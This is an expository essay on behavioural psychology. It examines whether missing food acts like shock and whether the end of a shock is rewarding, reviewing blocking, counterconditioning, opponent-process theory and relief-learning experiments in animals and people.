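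The test is easier to interpret than a measure of suppression. A shock cue makes a rat press less for food, but so could anything that distracts the rat or makes food less attractive. It is harder to explain an increase in shuttling by distraction or less attractive food. The increase also depends on what the cue currently predicts. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, found that repeatedly presenting the cue without shock just before the test made the increase smaller.

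In *Motivational Factors Underlying Aversive Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (2020), Campese, Kim and colleagues tested other cues, including one for no food. Signals for threats other than shock could increase avoidance, but the no-food cue did not increase it the way a shock cue does. They concluded that the effect is limited to once-neutral cues that the animal has learned to associate with an aversive event.

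This is a serious problem for the simplest version of Dickinson and Dearing's model. One defense is that the no-food cue was too weak. An inhibitor's strength is harder to judge than that of a shock cue, which visibly frightens the rat, so an experiment could miss a small effect. A weaker defense is that avoidance depends on a cue's link to the particular sensations of shock, which a no-food cue lacks. If that were true, signals for other threats should also fail.

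The conclusion also excludes the smell of a predator, which does not start out neutral. If a smell that threatening fails to increase shuttling, then failing the test doesn't prove that a cue is harmless or pleasant. The result supports the claim that a no-food cue and a shock cue motivate different behavior more strongly than it supports the claim that a no-food cue is not aversive at all.

The two kinds of cue also differ in extinction. A shock cue with a value of −1 produces an error of 0 − (−1) = +1 when nothing follows it, so its value rises toward 0 and the rat stops being afraid. The same calculation implies that a no-food cue at −1 should lose its inhibition when it is repeatedly presented by itself, but Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla found in 1974 that inhibitors do not extinguish this way.

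The original Rescorla-Wagner model is wrong in the same way even though it has separate scales for food and shock, because an inhibitor has a negative strength there too. The finding therefore doesn't count against a single scale in particular. But if a no-food cue affects the rat in the same way as a shock cue, the two cues should extinguish alike.

One way to keep the model would be to separate what an inhibitor signals from how unpleasant it is, as the failure of Senkowski and Vogel's lamp after 40 pairings also suggests. An experimenter could test this by presenting a no-food cue alone many times, then presenting it together with a new cue and following both with shock. If the no-food cue could still cancel an expectation of food but no longer blocked fear of the new cue, that would show that a cue can keep signaling no food after it stops being unpleasant.

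### One scale or several systems

In blocking experiments, a cue for no food can reduce learning about shock, but it does not motivate avoidance the way a shock cue does. These results seem to conflict, and whether both can be true depends on how the brain combines predictions of good and bad events.

Laurent and colleagues raise two possible explanations of transreinforcer blocking. A single scale of value is the simpler one, because the brain needs only to add the values and compare the sum with the outcome. But separate systems for states such as hunger and pain could interact to produce the same overall prediction.

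Laurent and colleagues see some support for separate systems in their 2018 study. A food cue did less to strengthen fear of a new cue when the rats had gone from hungry to full. The effect must therefore depend on the rat's current need for food, not just on its memory that the cue once predicted something good.

But values on a single scale could also depend on hunger. Suppose that a food cue is worth +1 to a hungry rat and only +0.2 to a full one. When the cue and a neutral companion precede shock, the error is −2 for the hungry rat and −1.2 for the full one. The smaller error would weaken superconditioning even without separate systems. The result rules out a scale on which each cue has a fixed value, but not one on which values change with the rat's needs.

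Burton and Balleine cite other evidence that specific needs matter. Predictions of food compete more strongly with other predictions of food than with predictions of fluid, depending on what the animal has been deprived of. This is harder to explain with a single scale if the animal values the food and fluid equally at the time. Even then, Konorski's links to sensory features could explain some of the difference, because two cues for food predict similar tastes as well as similar affect.

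The avoidance result is easier to explain with several systems than with a single scale. If one system handled missing rewards and another handled threats, both could reduce the effect of a shock on learning, but only the threat system would make a rat run to safety. A single scale would need another mechanism to explain why signals for different threats increase avoidance and a signal for missing food does not.

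To compare the two directly, an experimenter could first adjust a no-food cue and a shock cue until both blocked learning about an unpleasant noise equally well, then present each cue to rats that had learned to avoid shock by shuttling. If a single value controlled both learning and avoidance, the cues should increase shuttling by the same amount. If only the shock cue increased it, the absence of expected food could be equivalent to shock for learning without putting the rat in the same motivational state.

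## Turning a food cue into a shock cue and back

Blocking experiments measure what a rat learns about a second cue, but counterconditioning needs only one cue. The experimenter takes a cue that has signaled one kind of US and pairs it with a US of the opposite kind, so a tone that used to be followed by food is now followed by shock, or the reverse.

Turning a food cue into a shock cue, a form of counterconditioning, resembles extinction, except that shock replaces the food. Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, describes two opposite views of how extinction and counterconditioning are related. Konorski saw extinction as a kind of counterconditioning, because the absence of expected food and the presence of shock both work against the animal's expectation of food. The original Rescorla-Wagner model instead treats counterconditioning as a kind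 of extinction, because the prediction of food falls when food is missing, and by the same amount whether or not a shock arrives.

If Konorski was right, the two procedures should differ only in degree. With the same single scale and learning rate of 0.2 as before, the values are:

| Trials | Food cue, then nothing | Food cue, then shock | New cue, then shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
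| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.18 | −0.59 |
| 8 | 0.17 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| In the long run | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The food cue loses value in both cases, but its value falls faster and further with shock. It also stays about three trials behind the new cue, because the rat must first unlearn the cue's good value. This delay is the main prediction of reciprocal inhibition, the usual name for the mutual suppression in Konorski's theory. If food and shock have separate scales, there should be no delay.

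A cue for no food should speed up shock learning instead of delaying it. If the cue already has a value near −1, it should need very little training to become a shock cue.

### From shock to food

The evidence for a delay is good when shock comes first. *Classical-classical transfer* (Tait, Quesnel and Ten Have, 1986) describes an experiment that Scavio published in 1974. Rabbits first learned to close their third eyelid, the nictitating membrane, at a tone that came before a shock near the eye. Scavio then followed the tone with a squirt of water into the mouth, and the rabbits were slow to learn to move their jaws at the tone. The two responses occurred independently of each other, which suggests that the delay came from a conflict in the brain and not from eyelid closure making the jaw harder to move.

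The effect also appears in rats. In *Reinstatement after counterconditioning*, Brooks, Hale and colleagues (1995) paired a former shock cue with food. The rats took longer to start visiting the food cup during the cue than rats that had never had the shocks, but they had caught up by the end of 36 pairings.

In a doctoral thesis on rabbits, *Motivational Interactions*, Krank (1982) found that a shock cue severely slowed learning about water. Krank also presented the shock cue together with a new light before water. These rabbits later responded more to the light than did rabbits that had received only the light before water. Earlier experiments on superconditioned fear had not included this comparison with a cue trained alone.

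Krank's results for safety cues were less favorable to the theory. He made a tone into a signal for no shock by playing it just after each shock, and confirmed in a separate experiment that this worked. Rabbits given this training then learned about water faster with the tone than rabbits that had received no tones or shocks. Rabbits that had received tones and shocks at random also learned faster than the untreated group, and the safety cue gave no advantage over random training. Krank concluded that a shock cue inhibits appetitive learning but that a cue for the absence of shock does not help it. The two halves of the opponent theory may therefore need separate evidence, since showing that shock opposes food does not establish that missing shock acts like food or that missing food acts like shock.

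### From food to shock

Konorski had evidence for a delay in the other order. In 1956 he and Szwejkowska paired shock to a dog's leg with a metronome that had previously signaled food, and the dog never reliably lifted its leg at the sound. A sound that had signaled no food easily became a shock cue. But *Facilitation of Instrumental Avoidance Learning by Prior Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* (Overmier and Payne, 1971) points out that only one dog received the food cue, and that it had already been through a long series of experiments.

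Overmier and Payne used 24 dogs. For a week, 16 of them heard one tone that always ended with a food pellet and another that never did, while the other eight received tones and food at random. The dogs then learned to prevent a shock by jumping a barrier when a tone came on. The table shows their performance before they reached ten avoidances in a row.

| What the tone had signaled | Trials needed | Shocks, as a percentage |
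|---|---|---|
| Food | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Nothing in particular | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| No food | 23.9 | 36.8 |

The dogs learned fastest with the former food cue, although reciprocal inhibition predicts the slowest learning there. The bottom row is more relevant to omission. If a no-food cue were already like a shock cue, the dogs trained with it should have had a head start, but they received the largest share of shocks. Overmier and Payne did not report whether that group differed reliably from the random-tone group, and the no-food tone may have been only a weak inhibitor. Even so, the experiment shows no sign of the predicted advantage.

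Scavio and Gormezano (1980), in *Classical-classical transfer*, found a similar result in rabbits. Pairing a tone with water sped up learning when the tone later came before shock, while presenting the tone and water separately slowed it down. Tait and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence for competing motivational systems, but Scavio and Gormezano thought the opponent theory needed to be reinterpreted because the effect differed between water-first and shock-first training. They also suggested that the tone had become less noticeable to the rabbits that learned slowly.

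### Familiar tones

In *Appetitive-aversion interactions*, Dickinson (1976) showed how much the answer depends on the control group. Over eight sessions, rats pressed a lever for food and also received free pellets. For the paired group, the free pellets came during a 30-second tone. The random group received the same tones and pellets with no relation between them. For the unpaired group, the free pellets never came during the tone or just after it. The food-only group received the pellets but no tone.

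All the rats then had four pairings of the tone with shock, and Dickinson measured their fear by how much the tone reduced lever pressing. The groups differed reliably only on the second pairing, when the food-only rats, for which the tone was new, were the most afraid. The random and unpaired groups were the least afraid, and the paired group fell in between. So pairing the tone with food seemed to slow fear learning compared with a new tone and to speed it slightly compared with a familiar one. But the statistics clearly separated only the food-only group from the random and unpaired groups, so the paired group's middle position rests mostly on the averages.

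In a second experiment, with 32 new rats, pairing the cue with food again helped the rats learn to fear it later. Paired and random rats were equally afraid over the first two shock trials, but the paired rats were more afraid over the next two.

Dickinson explained both comparisons by latent inhibition, which is slower learning about a familiar cue. In this account, the random and unpaired rats had learned to ignore the tone. The paired rats kept attending to it because it signaled food, so it lost less of its capacity to become a shock cue. This explanation does not require food and shock to have opposing effects.

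Opposition could still be present without showing up in the results. The next table gives the value of four kinds of tone after different numbers of shocks, using invented learning rates to represent different amounts of attention.

| Shocks | New tone (rate 0.20) | Familiar tone, unrelated to food (0.05) | Food tone, no opposition (0.10) | Food tone, starting at +1 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
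| 2 | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.19 | +0.28 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| 8 | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.57 | −0.66 |

Without opposition, the food tone still becomes frightening more slowly than the new tone because the rats have heard it before. An experimenter who used only a new tone as the control would mistake this effect of familiarity for reciprocal inhibition. In the last column, the shocks do have to overcome the food tone's good value, but the food tone is about as frightening as the familiar tone after four shocks and much more frightening after eight. If the familiar tone were the only control, the experimenter could miss the opposition entirely or conclude that food training helps fear learning.

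This is why people have described Dickinson's result in opposite ways, each of which fits a comparison with a different one of his control groups. Dickinson calls it facilitation in his subtitle, but Bouton and Peck (1992), in *Spontaneous recovery in cross-motivational transfer (counterconditioning)*, list it among the experiments in which food training slowed fear learning.

Dickinson's data better fit the column without opposition. If the tone had started with a large good value, the paired rats should have been less afraid than the random rats at first, and they never were. A small good value is harder to exclude, because a food cue worth only +0.2 would be less than one trial behind a new cue, and rats learn to fear a tone within a few shocks. Unequal values might also explain part of the difference between the two orders, since researchers have not usually matched the strength of the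 food and the shock, and a strong shock could leave a much larger value to unlearn.

Because all of Overmier and Payne's dogs had heard the tones before, the experiment can't show how a food cue compares with a new one. The same limit applies to *Appetitive-to-aversive CS-counterconditioning, positive transfer of excitatory conditioning* (Johns, 2001), in which rats heard one sound that brought food immediately, one that brought it after a delay and one that brought none. Johns then paired one of the three with shock. Reciprocal inhibition predicts that the strongest food cue will be the slowest to become frightening, but in three experiments, with delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds, any effect of food training was to make the sound become frightening faster.

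The comparison sound in Johns's experiments was familiar, so latent inhibition could have hidden some opposition between food and shock. But that sound had also been played without food, while other sounds were followed by food. If that made it a cue for no food, and losing food is equivalent to shock, it should have had a head start in becoming a shock cue, but it showed no such advantage.

Dickinson's second experiment also includes a small test of omission. Half of the rats kept receiving pellets during the tone when the shocks began, so they lost no food. For the other half, the food stopped when the shocks began. If the missing food were a punisher, it should have increased fear in the rats that had learned to expect it. But earlier pairings with food sped up fear learning by about the same amount whether or not the food continued. The test is weak, because rats also press less while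 they are eating, and four trials gave them few chances to be disappointed.

### One tone, two responses

Mutual suppression also seems to imply that a cue for both water and shock will produce one response at the expense of the other. Tait and colleagues paired a tone with water for eight rabbits, then paired the water with shock. The tone never came before a shock. When they later played the tone alone, the rabbits moved their jaws as much as rabbits that had never had the shocks, and closed their third eyelids more often than rabbits in any other group. The responses occurred independently, as they had in Scavio's rabbits. Tait and colleagues considered this inconsistent with systems that inhibit each other.

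A defender of Konorski could answer that jaw movements and eyelid closures depend on links to the sensory features of water and shock, and that those links need not compete even if the affects do. But as Krank explains, Konorski thought that such specific responses depended on the underlying motivational state, so a strong conflict between the states should have weakened at least one of the responses.

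Results from an earlier stage of the experiment were more consistent with reciprocal inhibition. Rabbits that had learned to expect water after the tone were slower to learn that water signaled shock. They closed the third eyelid on 64 percent of trials, compared with 80 and 86 percent in the control groups. Tait and colleagues suggest that the water had come to inhibit the aversive system, but also that it might have become linked to the absence of the tone, which would have made it a poorer signal. They conclude that a cue has separate effects as a signal and as a source of motivation, and that the signaling effect can mask the motivational one.

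### Whether the old meaning returns

In the single-scale account, counterconditioning erases what the animal first learned, so a tone whose value has gone from −1 to +1 keeps no trace of the shocks. Bouton and Peck tested this by giving rats 18 pairings of a tone with shock, then 20 with food. The rats stopped freezing at the tone and began to jerk their heads, as rats do when a sound predicts food. Some rats heard the tone again the next day and others after 28 days.

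The rats that waited 28 days froze more and jerked their heads less. Rats that had never been shocked did not freeze more after the same delay. In a second experiment, food came first and shock second, and after 28 days the head jerks came back while freezing decreased. The rats had therefore kept some of the cue's association with food even after it became a shock cue.

Extinguished responses also return with time, and there are two other similarities. In an earlier experiment, Peck and Bouton found that a cue's first meaning comes back when rats return to the place where they learned it. Brooks and colleagues took a tone that had signaled shock, paired it with food at least 48 times, and then gave the rats a few shocks without the tone. The next day, the tone again kept the rats from the food cup. The shocks had no such effect if the tone had never signaled shock, or if the rats received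 them in a different box.

Brooks and colleagues explain all this by memory. A rat keeps what it learned in each phase, and the current place and time determine which memory guides its behavior. In their account, pairing a shock cue with food creates two new memories, one of the tone without shock and one of the tone with food. Extinction creates only the first. Counterconditioning therefore includes extinction, and that alone could explain why the two procedures share forms of relapse, without assuming that the absence of an event feels like its opposite.

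### When counterconditioning lasts longer

Neither Brooks and colleagues nor Bouton and Peck, in their first experiment, included a group that received extinction instead of counterconditioning, so their results can't be used to compare relapse after the two procedures. *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* (Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in people. Participants saw pictures of animals and tools, and half of the pictures in one category came with an electric shock. Afterwards, 24 people could earn 50 cents by responding quickly to new pictures from that category, while another 24 saw them without shocks or money.

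The next day, the extinction group's pupils again widened more at the category that had been paired with shock, but the counterconditioning group's did not. During training, extinction had activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps suppress learned fear, whereas counterconditioning had reduced activity there and increased it in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to reward. The two procedures may therefore weaken fear through partly different brain processes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they differ only in degree.

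The behavioral evidence is thinner than the brain evidence. Missing data left only about 15 people per group in the comparison between the two days, and several of the tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach. Skin sweating, another sign of arousal, did not differ between the groups. Pupils also widen when people expect money, so some of the counterconditioning group's decline may reflect a fading expectation of payment. Other recent studies in people have found less return of fear after counterconditioning, though Wirz and colleagues note that early rodent studies found it as prone to relapse as extinction.

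A lasting advantage could have causes other than the reward's opposite affect. Money makes a picture more memorable, and people in this experiment remembered the rewarded pictures better. Wirz and colleagues also cite work in which replacing the shock with a new, neutral event improved extinction. If a neutral event can strengthen the new learning, a reward may help partly because something happens in place of the shock, whereas in ordinary extinction nothing does.

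These studies also concern the absence of shock. Testing whether missing food resembles shock requires starting with a food cue. Any advantage of counterconditioning over extinction is then ambiguous for another reason. Pineño notes that a trial on which shock replaces food is also a trial without food. Such a trial should suppress responding more than extinction does if the shock has any effect at all, whether or not the missing food is unpleasant.

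Pineño compared a missing gain with a loss in a computer game. Fourteen students loaded refugees into trucks while a colored light signaled possible road conditions. With one light, half of the trips earned a point per refugee and the other half ended at a closed road, which left the score unchanged. With another light, half of the trips earned a point per refugee and the other half hit mines and lost a point per refugee. The students loaded fewer refugees during the light that signaled possible mines. The original Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no difference, because gains followed both lights equally often.

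Konorski's theory predicts that the students would load fewer passengers with the second light than with the first. But a player who felt no disappointment or fear should also have loaded fewer, because each extra passenger was worth half a point on average with the first light and nothing with the second. The students treated a loss as worse than a missed gain, but their choices do not show whether they found the missed gain unpleasant.

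## Relief when shock ends

If missing food is a kind of punishment, a missing shock might be a kind of reward. A rat will readily press a lever to turn off a shock, but the shock's end may be pleasant or may only return the rat from a bad state to a neutral one. The same doubt arose with the empty food cup. The best evidence that relief is rewarding would be an animal that seeks it, or a cue for it, while nothing is hurting or frightening the animal.

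### A fast process and a slow one

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, argued that relief is often a pleasant state in its own right. In their theory, the brain counteracts most strong feelings, good or bad, to keep them from going far from neutral. A shock triggers an a-process, which starts at once and stops soon after the shock does. The a-process triggers an opposing b-process, which builds and fades slowly.

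How the animal feels depends on the difference in strength between the a-process and the b-process. During the shock, the a-process is stronger, so the animal feels bad, though less so as the b-process grows. When the shock stops, the a-process disappears and the b-process continues alone for a while, which the animal feels as relief.

Solomon and Corbit also assumed that the b-process strengthens with use and weakens with disuse, while the a-process stays much the same. With repeated shocks, the b-process starts sooner, rises higher and lasts longer. This doesn't require the animal to learn that one event predicts another.

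As an invented example, suppose that a shock lasts 10 seconds and keeps the a-process at 100. The b-process climbs to 20 during the first shock and halves every 10 seconds after it ends. By the fiftieth shock, the b-process climbs to 80 and then halves every 40 seconds. The feeling is b minus a, so a negative number means the feeling is unpleasant.

| Moment | First shock: a | b | Feeling | Fiftieth shock: a | b | Feeling |
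|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second after the start | 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Just before the end | 100 | 20 | −80 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Just after the end | 0 | 20 | +20 | 0 | 80 | +80 |
| 20 seconds after the end | 0 | 5 | +5 | 0 | 57 | +57 |
| 60 seconds after the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | +28 |

The fiftieth shock hurts less than the first and brings more relief when it ends, although the shock itself hasn't changed. Solomon and Corbit pointed out that if relief were simply a contrast with the pain just before it, it should be greatest after the first shock, which hurts the most.

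### What happened to the dogs

Solomon and Corbit drew on earlier work in which dogs in a harness received ten-second shocks. During the first few shocks, a dog screeched and thrashed, and when released, it moved slowly and seemed wary. After many daily sessions, it whined instead of screeching. When released, it rushed around, wagged its tail and jumped up on people in what the researchers called "a fit of joy."

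The theory predicts this, but release also meant that the session was over and the dog could join the people in the room. A dog could learn what release meant over many sessions, so its growing joy may not have come from the end of the last shock.

The dogs' heart rates followed the shocks more closely. In measurements that Church and colleagues published in 1966, the first shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute, and the rate began to fall while the shock was still on. Within five seconds after the shock ended, it had dropped below normal, often by 20 to 30 beats a minute, and it took 30 to 60 seconds to recover. An 8-milliampere shock caused a larger rise and a larger drop than a 4-milliampere shock.

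After several sessions, the shock hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards was larger, sometimes more than 50 beats, and recovery could take two to five minutes. This matches the pattern in the table.

Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, acknowledged that this argument assumes heart rate measures feeling. The drop in heart rate might instead be a reflex that corrects a fast heartbeat and gets stronger with practice. The dogs' heart rates would then follow the predicted pattern even if the end of the shock was not pleasant.

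### Stopping and never arriving

People speak of relief when something bad ends, such as a toothache, and also when something bad they expected doesn't happen, as when a dentist finds nothing wrong. The first can be called offset and the second omission. Offset can make an animal feel better even the first time it is shocked, but omission can only affect an animal that has learned to expect a shock.

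Theorists have often treated the two as one. Deutsch, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation*, define relief so that it covers both, although they cite a proposal to call the second one "respite." The same distinction applies to food:

| | Shock | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | The shock stops | The animal finishes eating |
| Omission | A warning comes, but no shock follows | A food cue comes, but the cup is empty |

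Amsel's frustration occurs when an expected reward doesn't arrive, while Solomon and Corbit's theory is mainly about what happens when a stimulus ends. Even conclusive evidence that animals enjoy the end of a shock would therefore not show that they dislike missing food they expected. The closest counterpart to enjoying the end of a shock would be disliking the end of a meal.

Repetition should also affect frustration and the aftereffect of an event's ending differently. Frustration depends on expecting the reward, so it should fade when the reward is repeatedly omitted, as may have happened in Senkowski and Vogel's experiment. The aftereffect of an event's ending does not depend on expectation, and in Solomon and Corbit's theory it grows as the event is repeated at short intervals.

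Solomon and Corbit thought that the end of a reward is often unpleasant. A laboratory dog that received a single M&M wagged its tail and chewed, then became still and tense and stared at the experimenter's hand. It lost interest after 15 to 30 seconds. Solomon later described a small experiment on babies about 12 hours old. He woke them by putting the nipple of a nursing bottle into their mouths, let them suck for a minute and took the bottle away. They started crying 5 to 10 seconds later and cried for several minutes, although they would otherwise have slept.

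These may not be pure cases of offset. A dog that stares at the hand probably expects another M&M. The babies had little experience with bottles, but a minute of sucking may be enough to make them expect more. Even the first offset of an event can involve omission if the animal already expects the event to continue.

Omitting a shock can also involve an offset, because a warning of shock makes a rat afraid and the fear ends if the warning ends without a shock. Solomon and Corbit therefore predicted that the end of a danger signal would bring relief. The end of a safety signal should bring no fear, because the opposing reaction (the b-process) cannot arouse the primary one (the a-process).

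They found support for this in an experiment that Rescorla and LoLordo published in 1965. Dogs had learned to avoid shocks that came without warning, and they made the avoidance response more often during a danger signal. When that signal ended, the dogs responded less than usual for 30 to 45 seconds. They also responded less during a safety signal, but when it ended they returned to their usual rate without going above it.

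The same reasoning applied to food would make frustration an aftereffect of pleasant anticipation, and so more like a response to something ending. In 1974, Solomon and Corbit knew of no data on what happens when a food cue ends.

### Signals that follow a shock

In backward conditioning, the cue comes after the unconditioned stimulus instead of before it. If the end of a shock is pleasant, a cue presented at that moment should become pleasant too. Moscovitch and LoLordo tested this in 1968 with dogs that were responding about six times a minute to avoid unsignaled shocks. According to Solomon and Corbit, a cue that had come just after shock in separate sessions reduced the response rate to about a fifth of that level. Moscovitch and LoLordo reported that the dogs looked relaxed and showed no freezing or fright.

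Solomon and Corbit recognized that the cue might only have made the dogs less afraid. They suggested testing whether an animal would learn a new response to produce such a cue in a place where it had nothing to fear. They also cited a 1969 study by Weisman and Litner, which found that these cues can reward new responses, but they did not say whether the animals in that study were afraid at the time.

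It is also unclear whether such a cue works because of offset or omission. A cue just after a shock coincides with the shock's end, but it also signals that the next shock is some way off. Laurent and colleagues blocked learning about food with a safety cue that came on five seconds after a shock, so the cue could have worked for either reason.

Rescorla and LoLordo's safety signal is easier to classify because it came more than a minute after the last shock, probably too late to coincide with the peak of any relief at the shock's end. Solomon and Corbit could fit it into their theory only by assuming that hundreds of shocks had made the b-process last for minutes or hours, and they admitted they had no evidence for part of this explanation. The simpler explanation is that the signal predicted no shock.

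Timing provides some evidence that the end of a shock itself helps a tone become a signal that reduces fear. Solomon describes a 1976 experiment in which Maier, Rappaport and Wheatley played a tone to rats either 3 or 30 seconds after each shock. Only the tone at 3 seconds came to reduce fear. If the tones had worked only by signaling a period without shock, the tone at 30 seconds should probably have reduced fear somewhat too.

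But a cue that follows shock can also become frightening. *Backward Conditioning* (Spetch, Wilkie and Pinel, 1981) reviewed several experiments with this result. In one, Keith-Lucas and Guttman gave rats a single shock as they took a sugar pellet from a panel. The lights went out, and after 1, 5, 10 or 40 seconds they came back on and a toy hedgehog appeared for a minute. The next day, rats that had waited 10 seconds or less avoided the hedgehog, while those that had waited 40 seconds avoided the panel.

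Ordinary tones can have the same effect as the hedgehog, so the effect doesn't require a stimulus that might look like a predator. Mahoney and Ayres found that thirsty rats hesitated to drink when they heard a tone that had earlier been played just after a single shock, or four seconds after it. These results are hard to explain if the end of every shock is pleasant. They fit Solomon and Corbit's theory, in which the b-process is weak at first.

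### Does relief grow?

A theory that explains both fear and relief by the strength of the b-process needs good evidence that this strength changes. Solomon thought Overmier and colleagues had found such evidence in 1979. They gave dogs 300 shocks and presented a cue just after either the first 40 or the last 40. The early cue slightly increased the dogs' avoidance responses in a later test, while the late cue reduced them by about 40 percent. Solomon concluded that a cue can become a signal of relief only once repeated shocks have strengthened the b-process.

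The Rescorla-Wagner rule can also explain this result. The more shocks the dogs receive in a place, the more strongly the place predicts shock. Suppose its value is −0.1 when the early cue first appears and −0.9 when the late cue does. If no shock follows the cue, the error is 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1 for the early cue and 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9 for the late one. The late cue would therefore become a much stronger safety signal even if the end of each shock felt the same as before. The early group had also received 260 more shocks since it last encountered its cue, which might have changed how it responded in the test.

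The most detailed evidence that the b-process grows comes from studies of losing something good. Ducklings become attached to a moving object soon after hatching and make distress calls when it disappears. Solomon describes experiments by Starr in which ducklings saw such an object 12 times for 30 seconds each. When the exposures were a minute apart, the birds eventually called for about three-quarters of the minute after each removal. With two minutes between exposures, the calls increased less, and with five minutes they did not increase. Solomon inferred that the b-process fades during the gaps and can grow only if the next exposure comes soon enough.

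The ducklings might instead have learned that calling brought the object back. Solomon argued against this by citing another group, which saw the object for six minutes without a break. These birds called for about three-quarters of the minute the first time it disappeared, before they had any chance to learn that calling brought it back. However, after six minutes with the object, a duckling may have come to expect it to stay, so the increase in calling could come from a stronger expectation and not from a stronger b-process. Starr also did not measure how much the birds enjoyed the object while it was there, so the experiment does not show that their enjoyment declined as the calling increased.

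Drug studies gave mixed results. Solomon suggested that the brain's own opioids might be the b-process for some unpleasant events. If so, the opioid blocker naloxone should restore the full pain of a shock that an animal has become used to. Unpublished work from his laboratory supported this, as naloxone made a familiar shock effective again in teaching rats about a new cue. But naloxone did not increase the pain of formalin injections or change how much pain people reported from cold. Solomon reasonably replied that the theory predicts a large effect only in subjects already used to the pain, but this left the prediction largely untested.

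The theory is also flexible enough to accommodate many results that seem to contradict it. Solomon and Corbit said that some feelings, such as nausea, might have no b-process, and they had no rule for predicting which ones. If an unpleasant event ends without relief, one can say that the feeling it caused had no b-process. Solomon himself found it suspicious that none of the experiments prompted by his theory had refuted it, and he wondered whether it "overexplains."

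### Flies that approach an odor after shock

Experiments on fruit flies distinguish more clearly between a shock ending and an expected shock not arriving. In 2004, Tanimoto and colleagues found that flies avoid an odor that came before a shock but approach one that came after it. Approach is better evidence of a pleasant association than weaker avoidance, which could come from reduced fear alone.

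*Aversive Learning of Colored Lights in Walking Honeybees* reports an experiment in which bees received shocks during one colored light but not another. The paper describes the bees' preference for the light without shocks as "relief learning", but that light might simply have predicted safety, and experiments still need to separate these two explanations.

In *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, flies received a minute of shocks, then an odor 45 seconds later, six times at 15-minute intervals. They approached the odor when tested immediately afterward, but not reliably the next day. The approach was weaker when the odor came 90 or 135 seconds after the shocks.

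In ordinary spaced training, one odor comes with shocks and another without them. Flies learn to approach the second odor too, but this memory does not appear until 3 to 14 hours after training. It also depends less on how soon the odor follows the shocks. Flies therefore seem to form separate memories of an odor that follows the end of shock and an odor that was safe.

Relief learning also differs from punishment learning in more than the direction of its effect, and it seems to differ from ordinary reward learning too. *Memory decay and susceptibility to amnesia dissociate punishment- from relief-learning* reports that the relief and punishment memories fade at different rates and differ in how easily cooling the flies disrupts them. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* states that relief learning about odors appears to differ from both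 punishment and reward learning in the role of neurons that release chemicals such as dopamine. An odor linked to relief can attract a fly as a food odor does, even if the fly learned about the two in different ways.

### Pleasant to the body, unpleasant on reflection

Walasek, Węsierska and Zielinski found that rats pressed a lever for food more in response to a cue that followed shock, and less in response to a cue that preceded it. The increase alone doesn't show that the first cue was pleasant, because reducing fear would also free a rat to press more. But the increase persisted after the shocks had stopped for good. If the cue only reduced fear, its effect should have shrunk as the rats' fear of the chamber faded.

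People's reports of how they feel about such a cue do not always match their physical reactions. *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence in human pain relief* (Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues, 2010) found that people startled less at a sound when they saw a picture that had followed pain, yet rated the same picture as emotionally negative. People startle less when they see something pleasant, but also when they are less afraid, so the smaller startle might have reflected safety rather than enjoyment. The negative rating could reflect people's knowledge that the picture had appeared together with pain.

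The ratings changed when a second picture warned of the pain. In *Pain predictability reverses valence ratings of a relief-associated stimulus*, people again startled less at the picture that followed the pain, but they now rated it as positive and calming. All but one correctly matched the warning picture with the pain, so they had less reason to associate the other picture with it. Knowing when the pain would come may also have made them less anxious.

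Surprise may also affect what an animal learns about a cue that follows a shock. Spetch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wagner and Terry shocked rabbits near the eye, sometimes after a warning and sometimes after a signal that had meant no shock. The rabbits later blinked more at a cue that had followed the surprising shocks than at one that had followed the expected ones. After a surprising shock, an animal may still be learning what caused it, and may mistake whatever comes next for the cause.

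Even when people find relief pleasant, the relief may be weaker than the pain. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* cites an experiment in which volunteers felt painful heat that ended abruptly. They rated their relief as less intense than the pain, and as more intense after stronger pain. The theory predicts this, but so does simple contrast.

People also learn more readily about pain than about relief. In *Acquisition learning is stronger for aversive than appetitive events*, researchers kept volunteers in continuous pain with heat and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chili peppers hot. One cue meant the pain was about to increase, and another meant it was about to decrease. Ratings of the pain cue changed faster during learning. When the cues were no longer followed by changes in pain, ratings of the relief cue returned to their original level, but ratings of the pain cue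 did not fully recover.

### Relief in the brain

Continuous pain also lets researchers compare brain responses to unexpected relief and unexpected worsening. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* summarizes one such comparison, published by Seymour and colleagues in 2005. When the outcome was worse than expected, activity changed in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. When it was better than expected, activity changed in the amygdala and the left substantia nigra, a region that contains many dopamine neurons. Activity in the putamen, the anterior insula and another part of the cingulate changed in both cases.

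The results suggest that the brain treats relief partly as a better-than-expected outcome, like an unexpected reward. They do not show that the same neurons respond to relief and to food, because a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons and this comparison involved only pain.

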